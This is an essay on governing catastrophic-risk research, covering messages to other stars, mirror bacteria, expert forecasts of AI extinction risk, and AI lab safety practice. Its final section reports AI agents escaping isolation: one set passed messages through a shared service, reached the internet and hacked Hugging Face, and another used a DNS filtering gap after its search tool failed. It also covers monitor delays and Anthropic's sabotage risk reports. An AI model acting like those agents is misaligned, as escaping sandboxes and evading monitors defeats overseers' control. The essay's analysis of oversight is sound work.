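The owners of the largest transmitters could do more to control messaging at present than the United Nations could. Zaitsev named three radars that serve both asteroid research and messaging, at Arecibo, Goldstone in California and Yevpatoria. The Arecibo telescope collapsed in 2020. Weaker transmitters are easy to find, but their signals add little to what radar already reveals about our presence. So for now, a sender who wants to be heard hundreds of light years away usually has to borrow a dish from an observatory or a space agency.

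The owners of radio dishes could agree to lend them for messages only after a public review by people outside METI, with a deadline so that the review could not become a permanent veto. They could also adopt Billingham and Benford's modest proposal and require senders to publish the power, frequency, direction and coding of every transmission, so that others can work out who might hear it. These rules would not bind a billionaire who built a private beacon, but beacons are expensive enough that governments have some time to decide whether they want a law.

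## Ruling out mirror life before anyone can build it

Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, so restricting the work doesn't require persuading people who already can, as restricting messages to other stars does. Most estimates put the first mirror bacterium at least ten years away. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to help build one, recommended that nobody ever create mirror bacteria.

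### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have the opposite form of each such molecule. Existing life could not evolve into mirror life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once.

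In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, the *Science* article that carried the warning, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained why such a bacterium might thrive outside a laboratory. It would work just like the natural bacterium it copied, and it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. Immune cells recognise microbes largely by the shapes of handed molecules, so they might overlook it or respond weakly. Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. In the worst case the group could not rule out, they would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

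The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the 38, told Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) it was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria. The immune system's response is harder to predict. According to the American Association of Immunologists' *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research* (2025), some immune defences depend less on handedness and might still work, but it is unclear whether the cells that swallow microbes could kill mirror bacteria.

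### How the group looked for a mistake

Chemists had pointed out the danger in 1992. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) quotes their advice that people trying to synthesise life "need to consider these matters in detail before getting started". Few followed this advice. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting in February 2019 where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation. One of the synthetic biologists, John Glass, recalled that everybody thought the idea was "cool". No immunologists or infectious-disease specialists attended. The foundation then awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

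Meanwhile the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was studying catastrophic biological risks. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. By February 2022 Esvelt was worried enough to consult David Relman, the microbiologist who had served on the US biosecurity board, hoping Relman would find a flaw in his reasoning. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he asked. Szostak joined the effort, as did Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 funding.

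From late 2023 the group asked experts to attack the hypothesis that mirror cells, if anyone built them, would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because the body can make antibodies against any shape. Then he considered the earlier steps, in which cells detect invaders and grab hold of them. Those cells rely on handed molecules, so the body might not detect the infection. Glass said he "started feeling ill" as he realised that his own work on synthetic cells might have helped make a catastrophe possible.

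Calogero had complained that the best experts usually want the work to go ahead. In this case, several such experts looked for reassurance, failed to find it and turned against their own project. That makes their verdict more persuasive than the collider panels' verdicts. However, the signatories include only people the argument convinced.

### What they recommended

Adamala and colleagues proposed that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that funders refuse to support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins for a cell. They asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which can be useful as drugs, or on most research into non-mirror synthetic cells.

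The group made no exception for bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory. Such safeguards can fail through evolution or human error, and once a safe version existed, another biologist could remove its safeguards fairly easily. The recommendation would stand unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger, as Price would. The group gave no probability of disaster and called its analysis "necessarily uncertain".

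Before publishing, members briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, among others. They released a 299-page technical report with the article so outsiders could check the reasoning in detail.

### The meetings and statements that followed

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed an appeal against mirror life. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for work aimed at creating it. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

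International bodies have mostly agreed with the group. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits in mirror organisms, but described mirror molecules as "not a focus of concern". In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board also judged the risks to be low for mirror molecules but, in the United Nations University's words, "extraordinarily high" for mirror life that can copy itself.

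The United States went further in July 2026, when its new policy on pathogen research barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The government acknowledged in a footnote that it would need a new law to stop all the research the policy prohibits, including privately funded work. As of September, no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to Huxiu.

These statements provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Eleven of the 38 signatories advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit supported by Coefficient Giving and others. The fund requested the National Academies workshop and helped pay for another in Washington. It also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting recommendations for governments. Two of the group's four chairs signed the 2024 article. WHO's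 answers follow the article closely and add no new tests of its claims. If the original analysis contains a serious mistake, most of the later statements probably share it.

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the views of individual speakers at a workshop, including doubters, and makes no recommendations. One speaker wanted clear milestones at which research would stop for review, while another thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. Their unanswered questions included how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror cells and whether such cells could compete with natural ones.

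### Is the danger overstated?

David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought that the *Science* article exaggerated the danger and that the technical report was more measured. This was the opposite of the problem at CERN, where successive summaries had become more reassuring. Perrin wanted more discussion of the immune system's ability to respond, the complicated features that bacteria normally need to cause disease, and the large range of existing drugs.

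The group responds to the second point by arguing that bacteria need many of those features to get past a working immune system, so a mirror bacterium that the body barely noticed might do without them. WHO expects a few existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria and thinks chemists could develop more. But nobody could treat every wild animal and crop, and the bacteria might become resistant.

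The main remaining scientific disagreement is over how the immune system would respond to mirror bacteria. Some critics point out that glycans, the sugar chains found on cells, occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger reaction than experiments with isolated mirror proteins suggest. Hand's argument about antibodies doesn't settle this. Researchers could test mirror molecules on immune cells and in animals without building a mirror organism, and both sides support such experiments.

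Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, said in Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or stable outside tightly controlled conditions.

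Doubts like these lower the probability of disaster but give little reason to build the organism. Suppose there is only a one-in-1,000 chance that mirror bacteria would escape, and a one-in-1,000 chance that escaped bacteria could kill everyone. The combined risk is one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. Both probabilities are invented, but the main benefit of building the organism would be a new way to manufacture molecules that chemists can already make by other means.

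The main published dissent comes from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) argued that if such a distant possibility justified a moratorium on basic research, hypothetical dangers throughout biotechnology, physics and computer science would justify one too. This is the old objection that anyone can imagine a disaster, but Hansson's tests support a ban on mirror organisms fairly well against it, because the danger would not arise without the work and nobody has named a benefit of comparable size. Zhu accepts that prohibiting the creation of dangerous organisms, mirror or otherwise, "should be uncontroversial". His objection has more force against restrictions on early steps that might never lead to an organism.

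Zhu also raised the possibility that mirror organisms have always existed in nature. If biologists found some, they would have a natural experiment like the physicists' cosmic rays, showing that the rest of life had survived exposure to them. Biologists have found none so far. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that a way of detecting mirror life may now be available.

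### Where to draw the line

In September 2025, during the week of the Manchester conference, Glass told *Nature* that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror cells would be a bad thing (Gizmodo, *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life*, 2025). A poll at a Washington workshop a few weeks later showed less clear agreement. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*, report that about 125 people attended, many of them in university biosafety or federal oversight. Of those polled, 61% thought creating mirror life was at least moderately risky, and 36% did not know. Only 27% wanted to prohibit research aimed at mirror organisms at this stage, while 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure. Gillum and colleagues nevertheless listed as a point of consensus that "efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should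 not" proceed. Some participants may have opposed the work without wanting a formal ban, but the poll does not show a consensus for a ban.

The hardest choice is whether to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone builds one, because she thinks getting from there to an organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu's laboratory has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016, because it could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. He expects it to produce only small proteins, and says that a living cell is orders of magnitude more complex.

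| Proposed limit | Supporters | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A complete mirror organism | U.S. Government, for federal funding | Researchers could come close before the rule applied |
| A full set of mirror genes or proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Does not settle whether to allow a mirror ribosome |
| A mirror ribosome | Adamala and some other scientists | Could block a useful way to make drugs |
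| Review after someone builds an ordinary cell from parts | Zhu | Leaves less time to agree on rules |
| Review at a series of "evidence gates" | Participants in the Washington workshop | Still needs agreed milestones |

Ellington ranked the danger 382nd but also suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. People who disagree about the risk can still agree on where to stop. At a panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A ribosome limit would be easy to recognise, but Adamala and colleagues warn that new routes to mirror life may open up, so any limit would need regular review.

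Zhu argues that his checkpoint would leave enough time, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build than an ordinary one. But building an ordinary cell would teach researchers things that make a mirror cell easier to build, and governments can be slow, as the American funding pause of 2014 showed. It would be safer to agree on the rules before the checkpoint and use the new evidence to revise them.

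Researchers who make mirror drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly than ordinary drugs, have reason to worry about vague rules. Several mirror drugs are already in clinical trials. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, said in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early". But clear rules need not drive companies away. Gillum and colleagues recall that the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a pilot plant because the city's rules on recombinant DNA were consistent and enforceable.

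### Why early agreement was easier

Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be working towards a mirror organism. No company sells anything that depends on one. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost of creating mirror microbes at about half a billion dollars, and the two American grants of 2019 came to less than 1% of that. Most scientists therefore lost very little by giving up the goal. They disagree most over mirror molecules and ribosomes, where laboratories have worked for years and expect useful products.

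The high cost also protects against the unilateralist's curse, because few organisations could attempt the project alone. The UN advisory board expects progress to make the project cheaper and simpler, which would let more organisations attempt it. Funders' promises and the American policy would not stop a company that used its own money. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass said he could imagine a drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life and saying, "trust us, we'll keep this bio-contained". No company has made such an offer yet, and the agreement's first serious test will probably come sooner, when a laboratory gets close to making a mirror ribosome.

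## Finding out why experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk

Several scientists who had hoped to build mirror cells changed their minds after looking for a flaw in the argument against doing so. Experts have debated for years whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but they still disagree. Forecasting researchers have therefore tried a more modest procedure, in which they ask both sides for probabilities, have them exchange reasons, and look for future events that would change either side's estimate. This can reveal why people disagree even if nobody changes sides.

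### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports the main results of a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics up to two years ahead.

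Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and refined them in teams. They also wrote down their reasons, and the best explanations won prizes. An ordinary contest rewards predictions that come true, but questions about 2100 can't be settled in time to award a prize. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal from earlier that year, had concluded that such questions would need a new generation of tournaments. For dates after 2030, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate of these predictions scored highest.

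Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median forecasts from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
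| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The more worried participants thought an AI system might try to prevent its own shutdown, and could kill people with engineered diseases or nuclear weapons. They expected people to hand over critical systems because AI would run them much more efficiently. Others replied that people would see the danger and refuse, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions who live in remote places.

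Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap. In a later survey, some participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high.

The discussions hardly changed anyone's mind. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) calls it puzzling that people with a financial incentive to persuade one another exchanged millions of words without converging. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not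 for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern is consistent with that explanation, but also with a well-founded belief that the danger will appear only once AI is far more capable.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements properly.

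### Eleven people on each side

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the two groups of 11 people recruited for it. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this second group.

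Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for events that might change those views. By the end, each group could state the other's arguments well.

The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed about the chance that AI would cause extinction or an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention AI had begun to receive from governments and the public after the release of the language model GPT-4.

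### Looking for questions that would change minds

The participants and staff listed about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events that might happen by 2030 and would change someone's estimate. They chose 33 for forecasts of up to ten minutes and gave about an hour each to four questions. Each participant estimated the chance of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the risk if it did not happen, because the risks in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the participant's original estimate.

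Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks an event has a 35% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. To be consistent, she has to lower her estimate to 15.7% if the event does not happen. A good crux has a reasonable chance of going either way and would change the estimate substantially.

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the answers of one typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. They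 combined the pair's forecasts into a 22.2% chance of a yes, which gives:

expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The study's best question would narrow the gap by only about one point, or about 5% on its logarithmic measure. Most of the reduction comes from the concerned participant growing less worried if years pass without such a finding.

The table shows each group's median answers for selected events. Before considering any of these events, the concerned group put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

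| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
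| Major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. A theoretical solution would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' estimate, because the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Faster economic growth would not change the estimate of the median member of either group.

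### Different starting points

The two groups agreed more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would cause severe harm, such as large falls in population or well-being, over the next thousand years. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

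The sceptics and the concerned group also started from different assumptions about what normally happens. Many sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, while many in the concerned group thought survival would require a long series of things to go right. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only about 3%, so the starting assumption can almost determine the answer. Neither group had an obviously better precedent. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large mammals.

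One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, thought the sceptics' reaction was itself strong evidence, because a complicated argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction is probably not good enough. The strength of this evidence depends on how well such people predict AI, and by 2025 there were results against which to check that.

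### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had expected slower AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal had been 2035 and the experts' 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

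| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These results weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters because of their record, at least on how fast AI will improve, but they do not show that the experts were right about the danger. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly. The sceptics in the 2023 study had also said that progress on abilities such as coding and mathematics would barely affect their estimates of the risk.

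The Forecasting Research Institute has since started regular surveys of a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the plan to track the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

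Superforecasters now expect some AI milestones sooner than the experts do. Both groups saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all non-physical work. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the experts by 2030.

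This panel includes many economists and policy specialists, so its experts can't be directly compared with the AI specialists of 2022. But the superforecasters clearly now expect faster progress, which months of argument in 2022 had failed to persuade them to do. They have not become more pessimistic about its effects. About 70% of them expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. Forecasters can evidently agree about the speed of AI progress without agreeing about its dangers.

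### How far to trust the numbers

Very small probabilities are hard to state reliably. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, answers in the form "one in so many" were about a million times lower than answers in percentages. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic pointed out that an effect a thousand times weaker would still matter. The sceptics' first estimates in the 2023 study ranged from one in a billion to 3%, so their median of 0.1% doesn't show how much they disagreed.

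Estimates that depend on imagined events may be even less stable. Concerned participants spent ten minutes considering a scenario in which AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first, and their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%. Another reader of the institute's report found the METR question ambiguous. Avoiding shutdown might mean only that copies of a system restart one another, or it might mean breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Unless both sides agree on the meaning in advance, they could disagree in 2030 about whether the event has happened.

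The experts had also chosen to take part. About 42% of the experts in the tournament and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Many of the AI experts may have entered the field because they were already worried, so their median forecast cannot represent the opinion of AI researchers in general. Self-selection matters less for the 2023 study, which was meant to bring together able advocates of each view.

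The most basic problem is that nobody can score long-range forecasts in time. People who did well at reciprocal scoring, which tests how well they predict other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk. This would favour the sceptics if people who are good at predicting opinions were also good at predicting the future. But superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but those will test forecasts over only eight years, and the dispute is about the rest of the century.

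### What a decision-maker can use

The method cannot produce a single agreed probability. The two groups' final medians were 0.12% and 20%. The simple average of these is about 10%, but their geometric mean is about 1.5%. The study does not show which average to use, and a decision-maker who quoted either would hide the disagreement the study was designed to explain.

For some decisions the disagreement may not matter. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which for eight billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million lives. Spread evenly over the period, that risk is roughly 50,000 times the yearly asteroid risk that some collider physicists had used as a limit. One sceptic in the 2023 study said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When the tournament's participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers,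 among several threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. A government could therefore justify more research on AI safety without deciding which side is right. A ban on advanced AI would be much harder to justify this way, because the case for it depends on how large the risk is and on what people would lose by waiting.

The study also suggests which evidence is worth paying for. Almost all the participants agreed that the METR finding would be a bad sign if it came, though a few took some comfort in testers having caught the problem. The participants would learn very little from economic statistics. A regulator could pay for independent tests of self-copying and resistance to shutdown. It could have both sides agree beforehand on the wording and on what should follow from each result.

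## What AI laboratories do now and which procedures fit them

A regulator trying to find out whether AI systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown would have to get most of its evidence from the companies that build the systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, assess the catastrophic risk from their own models and show outsiders part of the evidence. OpenAI has also paused training twice. These practices resemble the procedures used in the older disputes and share some of their weaknesses.

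### Risk reports and the outsiders who check them

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on whether its models might act against their makers' intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a testing organisation.

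CERN had a similar arrangement in 2008, when staff wrote the safety report and a second group checked it. But CERN's reviewers made the conclusion sound more certain, whereas METR has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) also published an updated review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained how the two versions differed, so outsiders could see what METR had objected to and how its view had changed.

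Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to July 15. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR responded in October 2026 with its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

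Kent took a similar position on the Brookhaven collider when he accepted that the risk might be zero but found the argument for it inadequate. A weak argument matters more for AI because the evidence of safety will go out of date. The Moon's survival under cosmic rays will be just as good evidence in ten years, but METR relied on limits in capability that Anthropic is working to remove. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5, after the report's cut-off date, and METR gave its verdict 14 weeks after the cut-off.

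METR also depends on Anthropic for much of its evidence. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) listed its public sources, which included its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete. Anthropic supplied the rest of the evidence privately. In October, examples that Anthropic had left out of the 186-page public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Letting METR draw its own sample of incidents from the company's records would reduce this problem, even if some details had to stay secret.

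### Pauses, requested and real

AI researchers have tried to copy the biologists' meeting at Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference there that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. One asked developers to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". But none of the principles named an experiment to postpone, so people could sign them without changing anything they were doing.

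The institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months and to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced that it would comply. Unlike the biologists who called for the 1974 pause in their own field, most of the signatories had no training run to stop. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July. The limit was also hard to apply because developers cannot be sure how powerful a model will be until they have trained it, whereas a biologist knows in advance which DNA an experiment will combine.

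OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures in its own laboratory. In July it was testing how well its AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, could attack computer systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation left one another messages on a shared service for software components. They then used the service to reach the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

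On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a second concern, that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted the year before, a model that reaches this level needs strong safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore had a written reason to slow down before the dispute began. The biologists had no such rule and had to make a new case for each pause.

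OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Putting safety research first was sensible, because the 2014 pause on virus research had halted urgent work that officials later had to exempt. The two-week pause did not cover models that OpenAI did not intend to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the July break-in, but the other restrictions did cover research.

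On September 20 another agent got past the restrictions on its internet access. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it was supposed to identify a person by searching an offline copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried to query other search engines directly. Those attempts failed, but it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web names into addresses. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, this was the company's second pause in three months.

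| | Open letter, 2023 | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rapid progress after GPT-4 | The July break-in and Astra's possible hacking abilities | An agent in training reached the internet |
| Scope | All systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; largest run held separately | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
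| Exit condition | At least six months, and audited safety rules | Stronger defences and wider monitoring; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attacks on the defences |
| Who decided it was met | Nobody, because no pause began | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Length | None | Two weeks | September 20 to October 1 |

As in 1974, better containment was enough to meet the September exit condition. OpenAI also published the condition while the pause was still in force. But OpenAI did not say how many attacks the defences had to withstand, and it made the final judgement itself.

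There was already reason to doubt that judgement. In August OpenAI said it had designed its new controls so that one compromised job or service would not be enough to reach the internet. A month later, a run reached the internet through a gap in one filter. Either that run did not yet have the new controls or they did not work as intended. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers.

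The company was also slow to stop the run. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Under the August rules, they were expected to pause after 30 minutes if they could not rule out a false alarm about a critical security breach. Reaching the live internet presumably counted as such a breach. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though in September most of the delay came before the order. Its new automatic stop should help more, because it halts a job as soon as the monitors detect an internet connection.

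A company that pauses alone also gives competitors time to catch up. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at a staff meeting about pausing voluntarily alongside rival laboratories, although agreement might be difficult. In a policy statement, OpenAI said it would advocate international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that governments should change companies' incentives and help monitor them.

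On December 1, ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a more specific plan. Laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be set or what a company would have to do to pass. The proposed size limits for geoengineering trials had failed over similar details.

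### Checks before a model leaves the laboratory

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. It requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Isolation and monitoring |
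| Staff use | The internet, internal messages and the company's source code | Alignment training, filters and monitoring |
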